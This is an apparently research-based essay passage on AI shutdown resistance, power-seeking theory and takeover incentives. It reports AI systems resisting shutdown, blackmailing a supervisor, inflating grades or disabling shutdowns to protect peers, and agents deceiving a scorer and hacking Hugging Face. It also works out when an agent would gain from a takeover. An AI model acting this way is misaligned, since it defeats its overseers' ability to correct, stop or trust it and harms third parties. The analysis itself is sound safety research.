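Deferring is worth more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. It is worth 5 if the human is wrong one time in ten, so the robot should wait, but only 1 if the human is wrong half the time, in which case the robot should go ahead without asking.

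The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad, and this is not a coincidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *q*, where *q* is at least a half, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*q* − 10*e*. Deferring is better when

$$e < 1 - q$$

The robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure should ignore anyone who makes this kind of mistake more than 1% of the time. The robot becomes harder to control as it becomes more confident, although its only goal is to help.

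Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler would be a terrible judge of when to stop, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. A car that ignored the toddler would be acting for the toddler's own good, so its resistance would not be a revolt.

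Other researchers have found the same dependence on uncertainty. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less reason to let a human switch it off if it is too certain what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human reasons imperfectly, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. The paper warns against building AI on models that ignore such uncertainty.

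These results assume a great deal about the AI's goals. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, and it treats the human's decision as evidence about how to do that. An agent whose only goal is to pay suppliers has no use for this evidence. If acting is worth 10 to it, and the human would switch it off with probability *s*, then deferring is worth 10(1 − *s*), which is never more than 10. The off-switch game therefore describes an AI for which premise 2 would be false, as long as its overseers were competent. They would stop it only when its action was bad for people, so being stopped wouldn't make it less likely to reach its goal. The game doesn't include a method for training such an AI.

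### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) examines whether the structure of an agent's situation, rather than human traits, could make it tend to seek power across many possible goals. The paper responds partly to the suggestion by Pinker, Zador, LeCun and others that people who worry about power-seeking AI are projecting human traits onto it.

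In their model, an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward. Being switched off is a state the agent can never leave.

Suppose the agent can either enter the off state or walk into a building with nine rooms and stay in any one of them. If it cares only about the long run, it will choose whichever of these ten states has the highest reward. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent will choose shutdown in one case out of ten. In the other nine, it avoids shutdown only because one of the rooms has a higher reward.

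Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible rewards:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\**R*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting there. 𝔼 means the average over possible rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, since the agent has to accept whatever it gets. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3. With nine states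 to choose from, including the current one, the power is 9/10.

Turner and colleagues considered the ways any list of rewards can be shuffled among states. They proved that if one choice opens up everything another does, apart from a change of labels, and perhaps more, then at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second. The theorems don't require every state to be equally likely to be best. Shutdown offers only one future, so in many environments most reward functions favour avoiding it. The result comes from counting options, so it doesn't depend on the agent resembling a human.

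But the theorems describe optimal policies, and training doesn't produce those. It produces a system that did well enough in the situations it was trained on and may behave quite differently elsewhere. Turner and his co-authors left extending the results to trained systems for future work. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended them to many other procedures for choosing a policy, provided that someone could as easily have aimed the procedure at other goals. This still doesn't show which goals developers will aim for, or how well they will aim. In the original paper, Turner and his co-authors also conjectured, but didn't prove, that avoiding shutdown leads an agent to gather resources at other agents' expense.

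A more realistic model may be hard to find. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a model would need in order to test the claim that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. Among other things, the model would have to represent human extinction and let the agent take apart almost anything in its environment. If the argument for the claim relied on the agent disabling its safeguards, the environment would also have to include those safeguards and let the agent tamper with them. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but suspect that a model with all the necessary features would be too complicated to solve.

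### Random goals and trained ones

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that counting reward functions reveals much about real AI. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that sounds too easy, presumably a sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would choose, including whether it would avoid shutdown.

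Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many crimes he could commit against her, so most shuffles of his values would put some crime first. That doesn't mean he nearly became a criminal, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has made a similar point about cars. Most ways of arranging a car's parts don't produce a working car, but that is no reason to expect a car not to work. However, carmakers know how to arrange the parts, and it is still an open question how precisely AI developers can choose a system's values.

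In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, then works out what standard decision theory implies. Such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. Gallow found no bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. The three biases can also conflict. Disempowering humanity might leave less to chance, but it might also reduce the AI's later options because there would be fewer agents to deal with. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, and invited critics to propose a better way of assigning probabilities to an AI's desires.

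Defenders of the instrumental argument don't have to assign probabilities to possible goals when they know a particular agent's goal. The firm's agent wants suppliers paid, so they only have to ask whether shutdown would interfere with that. Gallow's result is a stronger objection to the broader claim that an AI we know nothing about will probably seek power.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the broader claim. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over those outcomes. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it can get roughly the same result as being shut down, as well as many others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the wider range. It will almost certainly take an option that lets it do better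 whatever its goals are, as extra money might.

Many pairs of options can't be ranked in this way, however. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One device, a shield, would let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another, a magnet, would let it raise the probability of any one to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 expects 1 from the shield and 11/12 from the magnet. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects only 1/9 from the shield but 1/4 from the magnet. Which device gives an agent more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

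Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. It predicts much less about an agent in a world of powerful competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want. He adds that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. But if several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the order.

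### Useful but not worth it

Even if power would help an AI reach its goals, the AI might not think that power was worth the harm done in taking it. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI that overthrew humanity would have to care so little about such things that it accepted a catastrophe in exchange for power. This is a much stronger assumption than the claim that power would be useful to it.

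Omohundro allows for this, since his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes drives as tendencies that an agent acts on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". The disagreement is about how often something will contradict them. Thorstad is optimistic because language models understand morality quite well. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering.

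The exchange is good evidence that such a model won't misread the instruction as a request for mass murder. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do, because a model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation and can understand what people value without acting on it. A more direct test of premise 5 is an experiment in which a model believes it is about to be shut down and has some way to prevent it.

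To prevent resistance, an AI's competing values must also rule out whatever means of resistance it can find. An agent with a firm rule against copying itself might persuade an engineer to copy it. An agent that never lies might mislead people by leaving out an important fact. A person of good character usually sees that such workarounds violate the spirit of the rule, but an AI that learned the rule from examples might not.

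### Goals that last

Premise 1, that the AI pursues goals over time, is the least certain premise for present language models. A model can play many characters, and the goals it appears to have may change with the wording of a request. Tarsney agrees that language models aren't very goal-directed by themselves, but notes that developers build them into agents that plan how to reach a user's objective and revise the plan as they go. Some theorists have argued that any highly capable agent must eventually act as if it were maximizing something, because other agents could exploit it if it didn't. Tarsney is sceptical of that argument.

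The commercial case for premise 1 is stronger. As Carlsmith observes, people want AI that can plan a birthday party, carry out a scientific experiment or run a company, all of which involve steering events towards a result over days or months. Even a temporary goal can give an agent a reason to resist. An agent that cares about finishing a three-week project has a reason to avoid shutdown until the project is done.

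Short-lived goals, however, are much less likely to lead to a takeover. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a year-long plan to conquer the world. Carlsmith regards this as a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of the universe. Developers have obvious reasons to build agents that care about next year's profits, but it is less clear why they would build agents that care about the next million years.

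### From resistance to takeover

Carlsmith has since said that his 2022 report left instrumental convergence too vague. Having *some* reason to seek power is not enough, because an agent also has to weigh its chances and its alternatives. He now asks whether an AI can plan and act on its plans, whether it cares about outcomes far enough ahead, and whether its incentives favour a takeover overall. One can put the incentives roughly as an inequality, if one treats them as amounts that can be added together. The AI has reason to attempt a takeover if

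$$pS + (1-p)F - I > B$$

where *p* is the probability of success as the AI estimates it, *S* is the value it places on the result of a successful takeover, and *F* is the value it places on the result of a failed one. *I* stands for its inhibitions, meaning how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or hurting people. *B* is the value of the best it can get without trying.

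Suppose the firm's agent measures everything by the percentage of invoices paid on time. If it took control it could pay 100%. If it tried and failed, the firm would go back to paying by hand and manage 60%. Its planned replacement would pay 95%. Without any inhibitions, the agent should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 87.5%:

$$100p + 60(1-p) > 95$$

If the agent dislikes deceiving people as much as it dislikes 4% of invoices being late, it should try only if its chance of success is above 97.5%. If it dislikes deception as much as 6% of them being late, it should never try, because even certain success would be worth only 94. But if the replacement will pay only 70% of invoices on time, an agent that doesn't mind deceiving people should try whenever its chance of success is above 25%.

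In every version, the agent has the same goal and would prefer to control the payments itself. Only the odds, the alternatives and the inhibitions differ. Similarly, rebels with the same kinds of motives may fight in one country and stay at home in another because war is feasible only in the first. The firm could make a takeover less attractive, even to an agent incapable of gratitude, by buying a better replacement and showing the agent that it works.

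Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to lesser forms of resistance. The agent may find it much easier to copy itself to another server than to take control of the firm, let alone the world, and it may lose less if it fails. One would therefore expect AI systems to interfere with a shutdown, or hide a mistake, long before any of them had reason to attempt a takeover. A takeover could also start with smaller aims. People who end up with great power often began by wanting a little more money or freedom, and an AI might too.

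The classic arguments avoid most of these complications by assuming an AI capable enough to take over easily and in many different ways. If *p* is close to 1, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and even a tiny gain is enough to make a takeover worthwhile. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. Inhibitions also protect people less against such an AI, because with many routes to power it can look for one it doesn't object to. If its only routes were to hack data centres or deceive its operators, even fairly crude training against hacking and deception might be enough to stop it.

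Critics sometimes point out that people have conflicting values too, yet hardly any try to conquer the world. Most people can get much of what they want through work, trade and politics, and none could defeat everyone else. That is some reassurance about AI systems roughly as powerful as the people and institutions around them, but little about a system that could expect to win.

The probability in the inequality is the AI's own estimate, which may be wrong. An AI that overestimates its chances might act too early and fail, and people would then discover aims that it would have kept hidden if it had estimated its chances more accurately.

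## What AI systems have done when blocked or threatened

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in situations much like the supplier-paying agent's, where the model has a task to complete and faces shutdown. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents worked together to break the rules of a real evaluation, and outside investigators were able to read their reasoning. Much of this evidence is consistent with agents trying to complete a task, and none of it clearly shows an agent acting out of resentment. But some agents protected others or gave up their own chance of success for them, which a simple instrumental account doesn't explain.

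### What would tell the explanations apart

An observer can't tell why the supplier-paying agent copies itself, because several possible causes are present at once. The firm has ignored a year of faultless work, is about to stop the agent from paying anyone, and has a newer system ready. To find the cause, a researcher would have to vary each of these separately, run the agent many times in each version, and see which change affects what it does.

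| What the researcher changes | Grievance model | Instrumental model | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treat the agent badly instead of well | More resistance | No change | More resistance if the scene now resembles a story about abuse |
| The shutdown comes after the task instead of during it | Little change | Much less resistance | Little change if the scene feels the same |
| The replacement will pursue the same goal equally well | Little change if the agent still thinks it deserves to stay | Much less resistance | Depends on the story |
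| The plot and wording change, but not the facts that matter to the goal | Little change | Little change | Possibly a large change |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-treated agent resists shutdown in 2% of runs when it has already finished its task. Bad treatment alone raises this to 3%, interrupting the task alone raises it to 40%, and doing both raises it to 60%. If the two effects simply added up, the combined rate would be 41%, so 19 percentage points appear only when bad treatment and an interrupted task occur together. Resentment might then be weakening the agent's inhibitions without giving it a reason to act. A researcher who compared only the 2% and 60% conditions could attribute the increase to either cause.

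Bad treatment can also change what an agent expects. An agent whose manager keeps rejecting good work has reason to think he will obstruct the next task too, so it might resist him without resenting him. The researcher could rule this out by having the bad treatment come from a manager who has since left the firm.

Each of the main experiments covers only part of this design. Hall, Imas and Nguyen varied how a manager treated agents but measured only what the agents wrote. The shutdown experiments measured what models did but varied instructions and threats, not how the models were treated.

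### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes its fullest version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

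The models had instructions to finish the problems but none to allow the shutdown. Adding one lowered GPT-5's rate to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's only to 72%. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt explained that the model should shut down even if this interrupted its task, but dropped to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind built a similar test and read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it reasoned. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was the request that triggered the shutdown. They ran each version of the test about 1,000 times.

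| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message might appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear instructions that shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same clear instructions, plus news that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
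| Original instructions, but the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over about 500 runs each.

The version with the late shutdown is the most informative. It removed the conflict between the task and the shutdown without clarifying the original instructions, and resistance disappeared. A model that valued its own survival, or resented being switched off after doing good work, would have had as much reason to resist after the maths as during it.

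The result with the newer model is weaker evidence than it looks. The clear instructions had already produced full compliance, so the threat could have had a visible effect only if it overrode them. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a better test, because even a modest effect might have shown up. Also, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could matter for a model that millions of people use. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

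Gemini often suspected that the shutdown was a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where it had advance notice and failed to comply, it wondered whether the warning was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume that the real task is to take the key without ending the game. Gemini's behavior seems to have depended partly on what kind of scene it thought it was in, which is close to the imitation model, though the scene was a game and not a revolt.

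Unclear instructions may not explain all the resistance to shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than their own, and they didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most. Thorstad finds the results more reassuring, because only that one of the thirteen models was hard to correct and the experiment covered a single task in which nobody stood to be harmed. He thinks this falls far short of showing that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

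In the discussion below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article, one commenter objected that the results are exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. One of the researchers agreed that the models were reasoning instrumentally about the task in hand, but said this was no evidence of a lasting drive for self-preservation. The researcher argued that if a model takes its goal from the prompt, an operator can use that prompt to tell it that obeying a shutdown always comes first. The commenter replied that models which work out in each session that shutdown would stop them finishing their task are about as dangerous as models with a permanent goal, and that an operator can forbid one harmful shortcut but can't list them all in advance.

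### Blackmail without an assigned goal

As Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave a version of Claude 4 access to fictional emails. Claude could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The study also tested models that had no explicit goal and faced no threat except replacement. According to the emails, the new system had exactly the same goals and would perform better. In a passage that a commenter quoted in reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Anthropic reported that most models still resorted to blackmail.

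On a simple instrumental account, the models had little reason to resist a replacement with the same goals. But some didn't believe the emails describing the replacement's goals. One wrote that the claim about the new system's priorities "cannot be verified", and others distrusted the executive because of the affair. An agent that doubts its replacement shares its goals still has an instrumental reason to avoid being replaced. Other models simply stated that self-preservation was critical, or invented an ethical rule that permitted it.

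Some of the reasoning also partly resembled a grievance. According to Anthropic, models often reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. They may have thought they deserved to stay, or only that replacing them would hurt the company. To find out which, researchers could tell a model that it had served the company well but that replacing it would clearly benefit everyone. If the model still objected, that would be harder to explain unless it thought it was owed something. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

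The setup, with its affair, deadline and compromising email, resembles a thriller, and a model trained on many thrillers may continue the plot. Researchers could test this by replacing the affair with leverage that is equally useful but less dramatic, such as an expenses claim that broke company rules.

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team traced much of the earlier scheming to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026). Without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The team added that businesses almost never write prompts like that. The effect of the prompts supports the instrumental model, since an AI with a more pressing goal has more reason to protect its ability to achieve it. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding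 that most models blackmailed without any explicit goal. The discrepancy may come from differences in the models and scenarios, or an emphatic prompt may also lead a model to infer that it is in a story where drastic action is expected.

### Models that protect other models

A few weeks later, Potter and colleagues (2026) reported a different result in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. All eight leading models they tested sometimes broke their instructions in order to keep another model running, though nobody had asked them to protect it. In one scenario, a model had to grade another model's work, which was bad enough to fail, and had information that a low score would lead to the other's shutdown. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, and the file containing the other model was too old to qualify.

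Some models inflated the grades. Others switched off the shutdown mechanism or saved the file anyway. Kahn reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the peer had a good record of working with it. Models protected even uncooperative peers, though less often. Knowing of a peer also changed how some models dealt with their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and 1% when it didn't.

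The instrumental model does not easily explain these results if the only goal is the one in the prompt. The AI's task was to grade accurately, and protecting the peer meant grading inaccurately. According to Dawn Song, who led the research, the prompts didn't stress the importance of the task either. Potter and colleagues conclude that models can pursue goals that nobody assigned, but Song told Kahn that her team did not know where such goals come from. The possibilities they listed include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overextended idea of harm from safety training, and a real preference for preservation.

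One model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, did object on grounds of fairness. It refused tasks that would shut down its peer, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. It did this openly, while most of the other models acted covertly. The protest resembles Runciman's deprivation on behalf of a group, but it shows only that Claude applied a standard of fairness, not that it felt anger.

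A takeover would be easier to organize if AI systems were loyal to one another and not to people. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the behaviour might be "something resembling AI solidarity". *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication on LessWrong, tested this by replacing the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job if the score was too low. Across four models, it found no significant difference between protecting the AI and protecting the human. The models may have been reluctant to fail anyone, whether human or AI. The samples were small enough that the test could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but it would probably have detected a strong preference for other AIs.

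The replication also makes unclear instructions a less likely explanation. In 99% of the runs where the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 broke the rules, an automated classifier judged that the model had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often but made Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 do so less often, so a single cause for all the models looks unlikely.

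The exact rates are not very stable. The replication confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more, but its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different results when it reran the model with the same settings, possibly because Google had changed it in the meantime.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

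OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

The test mistakenly included tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, which its designers estimated made up 30% to 40% of the total. Agents that got one of these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right codes. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its code improperly. So they set out to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding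 out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

These agents had a goal and something was blocking it, which is the situation the instrumental model describes. Nobody had insulted them or threatened to replace them.

### Leaders, lanes and vetoes

The agent that set up the main message board began by asking for help with its own impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could run longer. The first agent gave the second its notes and let it take over the research. An agent that cared about getting the task done had good reason to do this, while one that cared about staying in charge might have kept the notes to itself.

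The successor became the board's main organizer. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Many of these agents passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random, nine had received an assignment traceable to the organizer.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could announce that it owned a piece of work, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, an agent noticed that a shared file had disappeared while its owner was silent. The agent hesitated to replace the file because only the owner was supposed to. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But another agent proposed a risky step and allowed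 only about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to reply.

The attack on Hugging Face had its own coordinators, who divided it into "lanes" and assigned agents to them. On 11 July, participation rose rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%, after one agent showed that the attack could work. This resembles Granovetter's model of a crowd, in which each person joins once enough others have. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its assignment but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Gizmodo compared the agents to people swept up in a mob.

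But the agents had also just learned that the attack was feasible. If they acted for that reason, they would have attacked even if no other agent had. A researcher could separate the two influences by telling some agents only that the method worked and others only that their peers were using it.

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. By then, all eleven agents that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but many of their followers had stopped too and the attack had found little of use, so the drop doesn't show that the group depended on its leaders.

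### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents and tag the reasons they gave for joining the attack. All 100 had joined during the hour when the most new agents did, and each could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
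| Shared resources or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the software they had to break into reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

In the analysis, the main motive was judged to be learning about the scorer for about 60% of these agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

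The table has no tag for resentment, and the full report describes no agent as resenting OpenAI, its staff or Hugging Face. The closest thing it describes is frustration between agents. One agent told everyone to wait, then found that someone had altered its work, and suspected that another agent was reckless or malicious.

The investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including helping peers and deceiving people, but grievance was not one of them, so they did not look specifically for resentment. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour did turn up conflicts between agents. The agents' reasoning also included emotional language. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board, so agents could presumably have written angrily about being given an impossible task.

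The way the attack ended doesn't suggest resentment either. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. In the report's examples, agents noted that their access no longer worked, told the others or decided to wait, and none of them talked of retaliating.

Moral objections occasionally influenced what the agents did. One agent considered the attack malicious, so it refused to join. Another proposed to the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. A third agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the second agent obeyed, even though the agents were in the middle of a hacking campaign. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting humans and none that did. In terms of the takeover inequality, the agents had some inhibitions, but these seldom outweighed the value they placed on passing the test.

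All these findings about motive have substantial caveats. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it. Those systems ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. The investigators also did not have time to check the table of motives carefully.

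The investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI redacted some details, though the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. Even so, the reasons the agents wrote in the transcripts may not be what caused their behaviour.

With these caveats, the incident is a clear case of mobilization without evident grievance. The agents had a shared obstacle, a way to communicate, leaders and a feasible target. Social scientists who stress organization and opportunity over discontent would recognize all of these as conditions for mobilization.

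### Agents that gave up their own runs

The investigators noticed no agents free-riding by letting others research how to cheat and then using the results. Most freely shared what they found, often with no benefit to their own task. This is roughly what one would expect if copies of a model shared a goal, but these agents had separate tasks and scores. Some went much further than sharing.

Some of the group's experiments could easily leave the agent that ran them unable to complete its task. The main organizer appointed recruiters to find volunteers, often agents with little time left. One volunteer got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a gaming term for a character's permanent death. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its word, saying that the volunteer had already lost its chance of a good score and that the information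 would save hundreds of others. The volunteer reasoned that although its gut was against throwing away its remaining time, fairness favoured going ahead, and it appears to have done so. A third agent tried to force a restart of its own system at another's urging and was not heard from again.

Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had seen the code for their task in an improper way and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Let $q$ be an agent's own chance of passing, $N$ the number of other agents that might benefit, $\Delta$ the amount by which the experiment would raise each one's chance, and $a$ the weight it gives to another agent's success compared with its own. If the experiment is certain to end its run, it should volunteer when

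$$a \times N \times \Delta > q$$

If the experiment raised the chances of 300 agents by one percentage point each, it would produce three extra passes on average. An agent with a 2% chance of passing should then volunteer if it cares about another agent's success at least 0.7% as much as its own. With a 50% chance, it would have to care at least 17% as much. So the sacrifices may have required very little altruism. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to give up even a 2% chance.

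Not every agent was willing to sacrifice its own result. The one that first proposed a risky way of learning about the scorer prepared to try it, estimated that the attempt had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own result, and called it off minutes before submitting. An agent interested mainly in its own score would behave this way. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the agents generally saw satisfying the scorer as the only thing that mattered. This fits the fact that almost all of them were interested in the scorer, but not the fact that some gave up their own chance of satisfying it.

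The agents' training may explain the sacrifices. OpenAI said it had trained the main model involved "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", according to CyberScoop. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that training agents in teams can reward an agent for lowering its own score if the group gains more. Agents trained this way might come to value the group's success as a final goal, in which case their sacrifices would fit the instrumental model after all.

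Training may also have encouraged the cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that it had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the lesson that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers want. None of this involves mistreatment, so a developer who treated the agents well could have made the same mistakes.

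However, explaining the sacrifices by a goal of helping the group is a little too easy, because almost any behaviour seems to serve a goal if the goal is chosen afterwards. Some agents may simply have followed orders, as one did when it reasoned that it "should obey collective". Others may have drawn on the many human stories in which a doomed soldier volunteers so that comrades can live, which would fit their talk of sacrifice and keeping one's word.

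An experiment could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could train one copy of a model to maximize its own score and another copy to maximize its team's, then give both the chance to ruin their own run to benefit others. If only the team-trained copy did so, the training would be the likely cause. If both did, and did so more often when the request sounded like a war film, imitation would be the better explanation.

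## Imitation: learning resentment from human writing

A language model can behave like a wronged worker even if nobody has wronged it and a shutdown wouldn't obstruct any goal it has. It has learned from many accounts of how wronged people behave, and its basic skill is continuing a text the way similar texts usually go. On the imitation model, this may be enough to make it resist shutdown.

### From a story to a command

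In pre-training, the agent that pays a firm's suppliers learned to imitate dismissed employees, rebels, loyal butlers and fictional computers. Post-training made it much more likely to play a helpful assistant than any of these characters, but did not erase them. When the agent learns from an email that the firm will replace it in the morning, it becomes more likely to play a betrayed machine if the email resembles the opening of a story about one.

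The chance of sabotage is then an average over the characters the model might play, weighted by how likely each one is in that context:

$$P(\text{sabotage}) = \sum_i P(\text{sabotage} \mid \text{persona}_i)\;P(\text{persona}_i \mid \text{context})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only two characters the model might play. A conscientious professional would sabotage the shutdown in 0.1% of cases, and a betrayed machine would do so in 40%. If a plainly worded email makes the betrayed machine 5% likely, the chance of sabotage is about 2%. If an email that reads like a thriller makes the betrayed machine 30% likely, the chance of sabotage is about 12%.

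Whatever the agent writes also becomes part of the context. Suppose the betrayed machine would begin with a bitter remark half the time and the professional one time in a hundred. If the agent begins with a bitter remark after the plain email, the probability that it is playing the betrayed machine rises from 5% to 72%, and the chance of sabotage rises to 29%. Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect in attacks that trick a model into starting its answer with a phrase of agreement. Once a model has started to comply with a harmful request, it tends to continue.

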